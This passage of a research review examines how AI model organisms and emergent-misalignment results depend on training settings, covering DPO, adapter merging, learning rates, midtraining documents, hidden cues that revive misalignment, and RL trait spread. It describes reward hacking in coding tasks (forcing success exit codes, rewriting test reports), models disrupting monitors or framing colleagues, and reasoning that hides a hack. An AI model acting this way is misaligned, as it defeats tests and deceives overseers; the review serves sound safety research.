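| Gender | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

DPO did better for every bias, mainly because the models kept more of their medical knowledge. The same pattern appeared when the team used DPO to retrain 80 organisms that another group had made with SFT. The originals scored 47% on natural reasoning compared with their base model, and retraining recovered a significant part of the loss. It is unclear why DPO does less damage. DPO penalizes moving away from the original model, but adding a similar penalty to SFT brought no measurable improvement. The team also added a term to DPO that directly rewards the preferred answer, as SFT does. Without this term, the age-biased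 models gave the biased answer 17% of the time on average, down from 63%.

The other improvement in the table comes from merging the organism back towards the model it was made from. If W₀ stands for the original weights and W₁ for the weights after training, the merged model has the weights

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁,

where q lies between 0 and 1. At q = 1 it is the full organism, and at q = 0 it is the original model. Because these organisms use low-rank adapters, W₁ is W₀ + s · BA, and the formula simplifies:

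W = (1 − q)W₀ + q(W₀ + s · BA) = W₀ + qs · BA.

Merging is therefore the same as reducing the adapter's strength, and it requires no new training. In one model organism with a planted age bias, reducing the strength, q, to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before, while medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning moved back towards the original model's. The bias became too weak to count only at 0.6 and below. So there can be a range in which an organism recovers some of what it lost and keeps its planted trait. Researchers have to test for this range, since only 58 of the 315 merged models met the requirements for the bias, compared with 34 of 72 unmerged DPO models.

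Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against mixing in chat data. When they mixed in an equal amount, the organisms' reasoning became less natural in all six comparisons because it took on the style of the added data. For example, 11% of the solutions to mathematics problems contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. This does not necessarily contradict the advice of Minder and colleagues, who mixed in general web text rather than chat and were trying to remove a trace in the activations that the medical organisms barely had. Added data helps if it dilutes a constant subject, but the model can also pick up features of the added data.

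Evidence is mixed on whether healthier organisms give consistently different auditing results, which would let researchers correct for the damage. In an older collection of 19 organisms with harmless quirks, those that had kept more general knowledge were easier to read with a tool that decodes activations into words (a correlation of 0.76), contrary to the worry that damaged organisms are always too easy to audit. Among the medical organisms, the direction of the correlation depended on the bias. A similar tool detected more of the bias in race-biased models with better medical accuracy (0.49), but less in gender-biased models with better chat quality (−0.40).

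An organism's condition is linked even more weakly to an auditor's final conclusion. Of the 60 correlations the paper lists between a measure of an organism's condition and an auditing agent's score, only one survived a correction for multiple comparisons. An organism's condition can clearly affect what a tool reads from it, but nobody can yet predict the size or direction of the effect. Merging and DPO also only make an organism's behaviour more realistic. They do not show that ordinary training would produce the trait. To show that, a researcher has to train the organism using something closer to the original pipeline.

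### How much emergent misalignment depends on incidental settings

Emergent misalignment has more replications than any other result of narrow fine-tuning, so it is the best case for seeing how much such a result can depend on details that nobody meant to study.

One such detail is the length of the training answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a misaligned model can recover. They used 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one, and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. Throughout the training, they tested the model on the eight questions from the original experiment. It became misaligned, recovered after only about 40 safe examples, and then stayed aligned even when the risky training resumed. A developer might have concluded that misalignment is easy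 to reverse and does not return.

The team then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, the apparently instant recovery largely disappeared, and further risky training made the model misaligned again. They reproduced emergent misalignment themselves, so they do not dispute that it exists, but they conclude that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust it is.

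That finding comes from one model, and other work found that recovery does transfer widely. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models on misaligned data covering three subjects and four kinds of task, such as giving advice or summarising. Fine-tuning on aligned data then brought misalignment close to zero in most cases, even when the aligned data covered a different subject and task. The two studies are compatible, because aligned data can restore a model without the recovery being instant or permanent.

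The choice of test questions has a large effect too. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment carried over more strongly to questions with the same task as the training data than to questions on the same subject. A model trained to give bad medical tutoring is more likely to misbehave when tutoring someone about finance than when summarising a medical text. A study that tests only open requests for advice may therefore find a high rate of misalignment that is a poor guide to how the model behaves when summarising or criticising.

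Researchers have disagreed about whether mixing harmless data into the fine-tuning set prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* investigated this with Qwen models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and traced much of the disagreement to the short questions in the standard test. Longer questions substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment. Short questions may also miss misalignment that depends on context. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in harmless data can hide misalignment until a question contains cues from the misaligned examples.

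Whether fine-tuning has a measurable effect can depend on the random seed, so a study with only one training run might find an effect or find none. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each open model twice, with different seeds. Llama 3.1 70B showed no significant difference between insecure-code and secure-code training with one seed, but a highly significant difference of about two points on a ten-point scale with the other.

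Side effects also depend on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, misalignment fell by 76.5%, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance at writing insecure code. Stopping training early had a similar effect in several open models. One version of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task after eight of its 40 steps and showed no detectable misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining.

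The conclusion that stopping fine-tuning early prevents misalignment may be too general. All 12 models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice instead of code became misaligned, and none was still aligned by the time it had learned 90% of the task. In the code experiment, an early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one when the prompts were adversarial, which suggests that stopping early had partly hidden the misalignment.

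Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, give a simpler explanation of the learning rate's effect. Across several models and datasets, misalignment usually rose as the training loss fell. The team also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for changing the learning rate during the run. No schedule produced a meaningfully better-aligned model at a similar or lower loss. On this evidence, a low learning rate helps mostly because the model learns less from the data. The GPT-4o result could still fit this explanation if scores on the coding test stop improving while the loss can still fall. Comparisons between studies should therefore use models with a similar training loss, because a difference in misalignment rates might otherwise reflect only how heavily each team trained its model.

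Less is known about the optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into changes to the weights. AdamW has long been standard, though some developers now use the newer Muon. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that a model forgets less of its earlier training if full fine-tuning uses the same optimiser as pretraining. It also found that Muon memorised more deliberately corrupted examples than AdamW did (65% against 56% in one comparison), but fewer clean ones. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that the pretraining optimiser also affects how much a model later learns and forgets. Muon had the advantage with little pretraining data but lost it with more. An experiment on a small, lightly trained model could therefore favour the wrong optimiser.

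Both studies are about forgetting rather than misalignment, but Zhang and colleagues point out that emergent misalignment may partly be a kind of forgetting, in which new training overwrites the safe behaviour that a model learned earlier. If so, a mismatched optimiser could make a model look more prone to misalignment than it would be if its developer fine-tuned it. This would be easy to check by repeating the insecure-code experiment with each optimiser on the same open model.

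### When narrow training is the realistic case

Narrow fine-tuning is still realistic for companies that adapt finished models to their own uses. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) notes that developers sell fine-tuning as a service. These companies need to know about the side effects and the influence of incidental settings. For example, a company that leaves the learning rate at the default may get a more misaligned model than it would with a lower rate.

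Production training may be narrow in places. Askin and colleagues describe narrow fine-tuning, along with distillation from other models, as a standard step in post-training. Some researchers say that every stage except pretraining on web text is narrow, and that frontier models show the same oddities as a result. The critic of Arcadia's post gave the example that Claude is rather obsessed with being Claude. But narrowness is a matter of degree. In Minder's comparison, chat training left almost no readable trace, specialised training left a faint one, and only a single-subject dataset left a strong one. A developer's post-training presumably has parts at each of these levels, and an experiment on one narrow dataset is a better guide to the narrower parts.

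A dangerous future model might also share some of the supposed defects. A model that schemes against its developers might think about scheming in conversations where it is irrelevant, and its tendency to scheme might be fragile. In that case, an organism with an overly prominent, fragile trait would be a fair imitation. This is a reason to keep a few such organisms among the test cases, but no one has a naturally scheming model to compare them with.

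A good theory can justify extrapolation even when the training is artificial. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs even though the outputs are unrelated to the trait. For example, a student trained on number sequences written by a teacher that loves owls comes to prefer owls. There is a mathematical argument that, under certain conditions, this should happen whatever the training looks like. Askin and colleagues have since found that misalignment passes from teacher to student even when the student writes all the text and the teacher only scores each token. Explanations of emergent misalignment are not yet as precise, so the more direct check is to put the same data into a fuller training pipeline.

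## Placing the same data inside a full training pipeline

In a developer's own pipeline, the flawed examples from a narrow fine-tuning experiment would be mixed with a much larger number of ordinary ones, and other training stages would follow, including some training to correct bad behaviour. Reproducing these conditions costs more than a short fine-tuning run, but several teams did it in 2026, usually one condition at a time.

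### Training a trait in its original stage

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests whether auditing tools look better than they are because researchers add traits to finished models. The team built 61 model organisms from two small models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, with about a billion parameters each. Every organism had one of three harmless quirks. Some treated false claims about baking as true, such as that cakes need an oven at 450°F. Others favoured Italian food, and the rest brought up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters.

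The team instilled each quirk in seven ways. Six of them train a finished model further, using DPO, SFT on example conversations or SFT on synthetic documents, each with and without an equal amount of ordinary data. The seventh builds the quirk into the model's original training. Because OLMo 2's data is public, the team could start from the version of the model just before its DPO stage, make small changes to the set of 378,301 preference pairs, and rerun the whole stage. For the Italian quirk, they had another model rewrite the preferred answers in about 1.2% of the pairs, and for the other two quirks they added new pairs. The altered or added pairs never made up more than 2.5% of the data.

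A quirk that shows up more often is easier to detect, however the model acquired it. The team therefore measured how often each organism showed its quirk on 435 relevant prompts and adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the rates for the seven versions roughly matched. The baking organisms gave a false fact about 30% of the time, the Italian ones showed their preference about 12% of the time, and the military ones mentioned submarines about 75% of the time. On unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared in 0.14% of answers on average.

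The main auditing tool was an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. A second model, which was not told the quirk, tried to identify it from these descriptions. It succeeded 41.1% of the time on average across all the organisms trained in these seven ways, but only 10.8% of the time when the quirk came from the original DPO stage. With both the oracle and steering, which adds an activation difference to a model while it generates text, the organisms from the original stage were the hardest or second hardest to audit for every quirk and both base models. This pattern did not hold for the Italian quirk with a third tool, which decodes activation differences into words.

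Mixing in ordinary data did not reliably substitute for training in the original stage. Across eight comparisons using the activation oracle, mixing made the quirk harder to detect in two, easier in two, and little different in four. The earlier study of readable traces found that mixing weakened those traces considerably. The results may differ because Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the quirk constant, whereas mixing can also weaken the quirk itself.

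An organism can also be hard to read without realistic training, so a low detection rate doesn't prove that the pipeline was realistic. When the team distilled their organisms by training fresh models on their outputs, the oracle's success rate fell to 16.3%. When the organism supplying the outputs came from DPO on a finished model, the rate fell to 6.0%, lower than for the original-stage organisms. Distillation is therefore useful for making difficult test cases with little effort.

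The experiment shows much less about how propensities arise, because the team tuned every method until it produced the same amount of the quirk. The training details still allow a rough comparison of how many examples each method used. The table covers the OLMo organisms and counts only preference pairs that carry the quirk.

| Quirk | Pairs in the original DPO stage | Rate reached | Pairs in separate DPO afterwards | Rate reached |
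|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | about 9,100 | 30.6% | 2,688 | 28.5% |
| Italian food | about 4,500 | 11.5% | 2,560 | 14.5% |
| Submarines | about 7,000 | 80.5% | 368 | 74.9% |

For submarines, the original stage used 19 times as many examples to reach a similar rate. But for submarines and baking, the separate training also used smaller batches and a learning rate four times as high. The Italian comparison used the same settings for both, and the ratio was a little under two. These ratios are only suggestive, because the team was not looking for the smallest number of examples that would work, but they fit the expectation that an example has less influence when surrounded by ordinary data.

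The training data also directly demonstrates all three quirks, whereas in emergent misalignment it does not demonstrate the broad bad behaviour. An experiment with submarines therefore cannot show whether a model would praise Nazis after a DPO stage in which 2% of the data was insecure code.

### Letting the later stages follow

A trait learned in pretraining has to survive later training to appear in the finished model. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Alignment Pretraining* for self-fulfilling misalignment, the worry that language models might learn how an AI is expected to behave from the many texts they read about AI systems that deceive people or seize power.

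The team pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on 50 billion. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. These documents made up about 1% of the data and included news articles, science fiction and textbook chapters. The AI chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

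Each model had to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. For example, an AI might have to decide whether its successor should follow the developers' goals or its own. The team had based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of these questions and held out another 1,503, drawn from a textbook, to see whether the effect would extend to them. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before any post-training.

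| Questions | Ordinary text | AI discussion removed | Bad examples added | Good examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to write the documents | 45 | 31 | 51 | 9 |
| Kept back | 40 | 22 | 40 | 6 |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to the new questions, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not. Tice and colleagues then post-trained all four models the same way, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

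The effect of the bad examples reversed after post-training, when the model that had read about misbehaving AIs made fewer bad choices than the model that had not. The team suggests that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to target. A researcher who stopped after pretraining would have reported a small harm from data that did some good in this pipeline. The order of training mattered here too, since some versions that received the bad examples only near the end of training stayed more misaligned after post-training.

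Unlike a current developer's pipeline, this one had no reinforcement learning, and its models were too weak for any test more demanding than a choice between two options. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a repeat of the experiment that addressed both gaps. It started with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, after ordinary pretraining. One copy trained on 230,000 of Tice's documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens), a second trained on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third skipped this step. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions.

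On Tice's questions, the three models ranked as expected, with the one trained on the good documents doing best and the one trained on the bad documents doing worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the questions from the textbook. All three models chose well much more often than Tice's had.

The order did not hold in OpenAI's seven chat tests, which included questions about the model's goals, a scenario that tempts it to blackmail someone, and a deception test built from real ChatGPT conversations. On five of the seven, the model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents scored about the same. The model trained on good documents did better on the blackmail test, but the one trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set,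 possibly because the documents made alignment a more prominent subject, whether their stories ended well or badly. OpenAI also raises the possibility that the documents made the models better at recognising a test.

In the agentic tests, the models could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks. Their average scores did not differ significantly. The model with good documents did best on the individual tests about colluding with another agent and falsifying logs, and worst on one about checking a long document.

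So the effect faded as the tests became less like the documents. This is consistent with the results of Tice and colleagues, who had tested only the kind of question on which OpenAI also found an effect. But that kind of question would have been a misleading stand-in for agentic work. In the terms used earlier for the gap between small experiments and real training, the proxy outcome accounted for much of the apparent success.

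This kind of midtraining may still work under other conditions. OpenAI tested only fictional scenarios and added them at only one point in training. Other documents could explain the rules a model should follow or show it reasoning about them, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. The team also left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, which made the pipeline less realistic. Safety training could strengthen what the documents taught, or it could make all three models behave well enough that the documents no longer mattered.

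Other developers have had better results. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that documents about its written constitution for Claude improved behaviour on agentic tests outside the training data, and that the improvement could last through later reinforcement learning.

### How later data can override earlier data

Baines and colleagues looked for conditions that might explain such conflicting results. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and midtrained models on documents about AI dispatchers. In some documents the dispatchers followed a charter of fairness rules, and in others they looked for the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. These examples didn't show the model which approach to prefer, so any preference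 had to come from somewhere else.

When the two approaches later conflicted, the models mostly did what their documents had described. A 110-billion-parameter model trained on 190 million tokens of midtraining data followed the charter 90% of the time, and its counterpart chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite approach. The rate of following the charter fell to 13%, and the rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell to 46%.

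The amount of later training therefore doesn't reliably predict whether an earlier effect will survive. The preference survived thousands of examples that were neutral between the two approaches, but 164 examples that bore directly on it reversed it. A developer's post-training data comes from many sources, so some of it very likely conflicts with what the developer tried to teach earlier. By the same reasoning, a bad propensity from pretraining might survive a lot of post-training that doesn't address it.

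The later training method also mattered. In a 26-billion-parameter model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control when the later training was supervised fine-tuning on the neutral examples, and by 8 points when it was reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it often discussed the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still picked the cheapest crew.

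Asking the model ordinary questions would not have revealed any of this. After the 164 conflicting examples, the model still answered questions about the charter's clauses correctly and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. These results come from a simple fictional task, mostly with one training run per condition, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other settings. But the gap between the models' stated values and their choices is large enough that repeating the training with another seed seems unlikely to close it.

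### Corrective training and hidden cues

Developers also train models to behave well, which might undo what the models learned from flawed data. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on the insecure-code examples and then on up to 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations. By the usual standards, training on all 10,000 worked. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions from the original experiment, and it did about as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

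The team then asked the same eight questions and added an instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string. The questions still had nothing to do with programming, but the format resembled the insecure-code data. The rate of misaligned answers rose about tenfold, to 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same instruction.

This is thin evidence on its own. The team collected 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three training runs, so 0.41% is about ten answers in 2,400, and two of the questions produced most of the effect. Mixing the two kinds of data in a single fine-tuning run gave much stronger results. When insecure code made up a fifth of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the Python instruction. Without the instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when insecure code made up 90% of the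 mixture.

The cue can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. As in ordinary emergent misalignment, the bad behaviour extended beyond the subject of the training data, but it appeared in a narrower range of circumstances.

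A standard test cannot distinguish this from a behaviour that has gone. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers at a rate p₀ to ordinary prompts and at a rate p₁ to prompts containing the cue. If a fraction c of the test prompts contain the cue, the test will measure

r = (1 − c)p₀ + c · p₁.

p₀ is close to zero whether corrective training has removed the behaviour or made it conditional on the cue, but p₁ is close to zero only if the behaviour has been removed. Standard questions rarely contain the cue, so c is close to zero and r is close to p₀ in both cases. Even if one prompt in 100 contained the cue and p₁ were 22.3%, those prompts would add only about 0.2 percentage points to r.

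To separate the two, a researcher has to ask the same questions with and without the cue. The cue might also change the behaviour of a model that has never seen the flawed data, so a control model has to answer both versions as well. The quantity of interest is then

D = (p₁ − p₀ in the trained model) − (p₁ − p₀ in the control).

If the effect has disappeared, D should be about zero. For the model trained on one-fifth insecure code, with the original GPT-4o as the control, D is about 22 percentage points. A second useful control is a model given the corrective training but not the flawed data, because the corrective data may have side effects.

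The test also has to be large enough to detect rare misaligned answers. If the true rate is 0.41% and answers are independent, a sample of 100 would contain no misaligned answers about two times in three. A researcher would need about 730 answers containing the cue to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

A bigger problem is knowing which cue to try. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that a tester who has not seen the flawed data would guess it, and some of their cues were very strange. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on a few answers that matched Hitler's biography, under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The instruction was supposed to keep the persona from appearing elsewhere, and without it the models rarely identified themselves as Hitler. But they did so at substantial rates when told the opposite, never to adopt any unexpected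 characters.

Developers have an advantage over outside testers here because they hold the training data. They can take the formats, subjects and standard instructions from each dataset they are unsure about and add them to ordinary test questions. This won't help with flaws in datasets nobody suspects, so a result of zero covers only the cues tested.

The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's midtraining experiment. The documents affected answers to questions that resembled them but had no consistent effect on more distant tests, roughly as expected if the model had learned a conditional tendency. However, the tests also differed in content and difficulty, so the comparison was not matched. A matched version would give the models the same agentic tasks twice, once with wording and details borrowed from the documents and once without them.

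### When in training the data enters

A small fine-tuning experiment also puts its data at the end of training, and recent work suggests that this affects how long the result persists. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small models in three stages. In one version, the model trained first on general web text, then on text about music, and finally on text about chemistry. The researchers varied how much of the music text they also mixed into the first stage, and measured how well the model predicted music text before and after the chemistry stage.

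They trained each model on music until it stopped improving. By then, the models that had seen some music early were hardly any better at predicting it than those that had not. But after the chemistry training, the models with early exposure had forgotten less of the music. Two models can therefore get the same score on a test and still differ in how much they will forget in the next stage of training.

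The models with early exposure had also seen more music text in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every model saw each music text exactly once. Moving more of these texts into the first stage made the models worse at music immediately after the second stage, but better at retaining it after the third. Models retained the most when the texts were divided between the first two stages. The models had at most a billion parameters, and the experiment tested a capability, predicting text about music, so a propensity might not behave the same way.

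The closest evidence for propensities comes from Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wrote a constitution for an AI assistant and inserted short comments in the assistant's voice into about 10% of the pretraining documents, each judging the document by the constitution's values. One model was trained on these comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only in the final phase. Both models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning.

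Early exposure reduced the rate of risky choices more than late exposure did on moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. The difference was about 19 percentage points for models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, but only about 4 points for models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. A team that ran only the smaller experiment might have concluded that timing hardly mattered.

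Late exposure worked as well as early exposure, or slightly better, at making models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Early exposure's advantage on the dilemmas shrank when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary answers instead of answers written in the same persona. When they trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, values weakened in all of them, but the models with early exposure stayed ahead.

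Tice and colleagues found less reason to start early. Before post-training, adding their documents late changed the models' choices the most. After post-training, the model that had seen good examples throughout training made bad choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that had seen only about a tenth as many, all in the last 1% of training. The studies differ in too many ways to tell why they disagree. One plausible reason is that Tice's questions closely resembled the documents, so recent exposure may have been enough, while the dilemmas required the models to apply their values to something new.

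Neither study included reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether an early start still helps after a current developer's full post-training. For the insecure-code experiment, these results suggest that putting the flawed examples last probably makes their immediate effect larger than scattering them through pretraining would, but may also make the effect easier for later training to remove. If so, a low rate of misalignment straight after pretraining would be less reassuring than the same rate in a model fine-tuned on the flawed code at the end.

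## Propensities that arise during reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, a researcher can read every example the model will imitate. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own attempts instead, so it can develop tendencies that nobody wrote into the training data. Most of the small experiments described so far leave out RL.

### How a tendency grows without an example

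Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common RL method for language models. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts at a programming problem pass the tests and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the passing attempts have an advantage of 1.7 and the failing ones −0.6. Training then makes everything about the two passing attempts more likely, including their tone and habits of reasoning. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

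Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied traits that RL makes more or less common without targeting them. They describe the process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z is 1 for an attempt that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, so z̄ is the share of attempts with the trait. The weight w is how strongly training favours an attempt, and w̄ is its average. Suppose a model thinks about how the grader works in 10% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, its other attempts succeed 40% of the time, and training favours attempts in proportion to their success. Then w̄ is 0.42, the covariance is 0.06 − 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.018, and the trait's share rises by 0.018/0.42, or 4.3 percentage points. After ten such rounds, the share would be over 86%.

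The trait grows as long as it accompanies success, even if it doesn't cause it. In language models trained with GRPO, Soubki and colleagues' estimates from the equation closely tracked the traits they measured.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* takes a similar approach to forecasting. In its formula, a behaviour's log-weight, which determines how likely the behaviour is, grows in each batch by

κη · π · Ā,

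where π is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. Suppose one behaviour appears in one attempt in 1,000 and has an average advantage of 1.5, while another appears in one in ten and has an advantage of only 0.15. The common behaviour initially grows ten times as fast. The Beam team fitted the constant to a single run and found that prevalence before RL, combined with advantage, predicted the changes better than prevalence alone. This is encouraging for early testing, because a developer can measure both quantities before spending much on RL. But it can only do so for behaviours that somebody thinks to count and that already appear in the samples.

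RL may never reinforce a behaviour that is very rare beforehand. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes models playing a game in which a familiar key usually works but a hammer is sometimes the better choice. When 1 in 23 decisions in the earlier training text used the hammer, models learned to switch to it in nine of ten runs with small groups of attempts. When the switch was rarer, RL strengthened the existing habit instead. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules during RL, yet the probability that it would use the hammer under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. So a tendency can spread to situations where RL never rewarded it.

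*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) examines the strange, seemingly nonsensical language that sometimes appears in models' written reasoning. It proves that RL on tasks with checkable answers permits unlimited drift of this kind, while supervised fine-tuning does not. In the paper's experiments, the drift arose on new kinds of task, where the model could not simply draw on behaviour it had already learned. A small study that uses only tasks the model can already do might therefore miss it.

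### An open reproduction of misalignment from reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by making a program's tests report success when the program doesn't work. If a training task allows this, RL will favour attempts that exploit it, along with whatever tendencies accompany them. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's finding that models which learned to hack in the company's own RL environments showed misalignment on unrelated tests. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, could not see Anthropic's training or its models' weights, so they used open models and tools.

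They chose Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models, with 20 and 120 billion. They could start from a published version of Olmo that had not yet been through post-training, but had to use the finished GPT-OSS models.

The team next taught the models about three shortcuts in two ways. In the prompted setting, the instructions for each coding task described the shortcuts in plain English and asked the model not to use them. In the document setting, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic articles, blog posts and research papers about the shortcuts, with no ordinary text mixed in. It then trained on 100,000 examples of following instructions, and the coding tasks contained no hints.

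For the RL stage, the team used competitive programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. The model could cheat by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, by ending the program with a success code before the tests ran, or by rewriting the test report so that everything passed. An attempt earned one point for laying out its reasoning correctly and four more if the tests then passed. On most problems, an honest attempt would therefore likely earn one point and a successful hack five.

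Finally, the team gave the trained models four misalignment tests: the questions from the original insecure-code experiment, a set of questions about alignment, a scenario in which the model could disrupt a monitor, and one in which it could frame a colleague. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers under a strict rule that excluded gibberish and confusion, which earlier judges had often mistaken for misalignment in small models.

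All four models learned to hack in the prompted setting under most of the configurations tried, but only the two Olmo models did so in the document setting. The table shows the percentage of their answers that were misaligned.

| Model | Original questions | Alignment questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 65 | 12.8 |
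| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 39 | 10.0 |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9 | 25 | 6.3 |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15 | 15 | 5.7 |

The two 7B runs differed only in the random seed, yet seed 1 framed the colleague 65% of the time and seed 2 did so 39% of the time. The overall score ranks seed 1 as more misaligned, but seed 2 did worse on each of the other three tests. The score is also hard to interpret because it is the sum of the four rates divided by six. The team dropped two of Anthropic's six tests as unsuitable for open models and seems to have counted them as zeros. Seed 1 would score about 19% if the rates were averaged over the four remaining tests.

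RL may be especially prone to such differences between seeds, because the model generates its own training data and a chance event early in training can affect everything that follows. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of process "rich-get-richer". *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) gives an extreme example from a toy project, in which a 2-billion-parameter model chose its own rewards in 60 runs, with the same prompts in the same order. Some of the models claimed human-like feelings, one kind professed love for the universe, and another produced hyphenated nonsense. A reward fixed by a developer should constrain the outcome much more, but evidently not enough to make the two Olmo runs turn out alike.

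The institute's main control was a model that went through the same RL with the shortcuts disabled. Olmo 32B's misalignment rose significantly compared with this control. The rise for Olmo 7B was less clear, because its control had also drifted slightly towards misalignment. In Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, the documents raised the overall misalignment score before any RL. Anyone who compared the finished models with the originals would wrongly attribute some of that increase to hacking.

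The GPT-OSS models never learned to hack in the document setting with either seed, even though the team enlarged the groups of attempts and encouraged more exploration. Training on the documents taught all the models about the shortcuts, but they hardly ever used them without encouragement, so RL had little hacking to reinforce. When the team accidentally combined the documents with the prompts, GPT-OSS learned to hack too, and misalignment rose in the 20-billion-parameter model and fell in the larger one. The failed runs don't show that GPT-OSS would stay aligned after learning to hack, because it never learned to hack in those runs.

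### What the KL penalty changed

Developers often add a term to the RL objective that discourages the model from moving too far from where it started. The usual choice is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In its basic form, training maximises

average reward − β · average of log(p(y) / p₀(y)),

where y is an answer from the model being trained, p(y) is the probability it now gives that answer, and p₀(y) is the probability before RL. If nothing has changed, the logarithm is zero and so is the penalty. Suppose the original model would have written a certain hack once in 10,000 attempts and the trained model writes it every time. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2, so at β = 0.02 the penalty is about 0.18, which is small beside four points for passing the tests. This fits what the institute saw, since its models usually learned to hack with or without the penalty.

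The penalty seemed to affect the reasoning. At β = 0.02, the Olmo models more often reasoned about solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack anyway. With no penalty, they more often discussed the hack openly. A plausible explanation is that the reward depended almost entirely on the submitted code, so the model could keep the penalty low by reasoning much as it had before. Golechha and colleagues compared only a few runs, so they do not claim to have established the effect.

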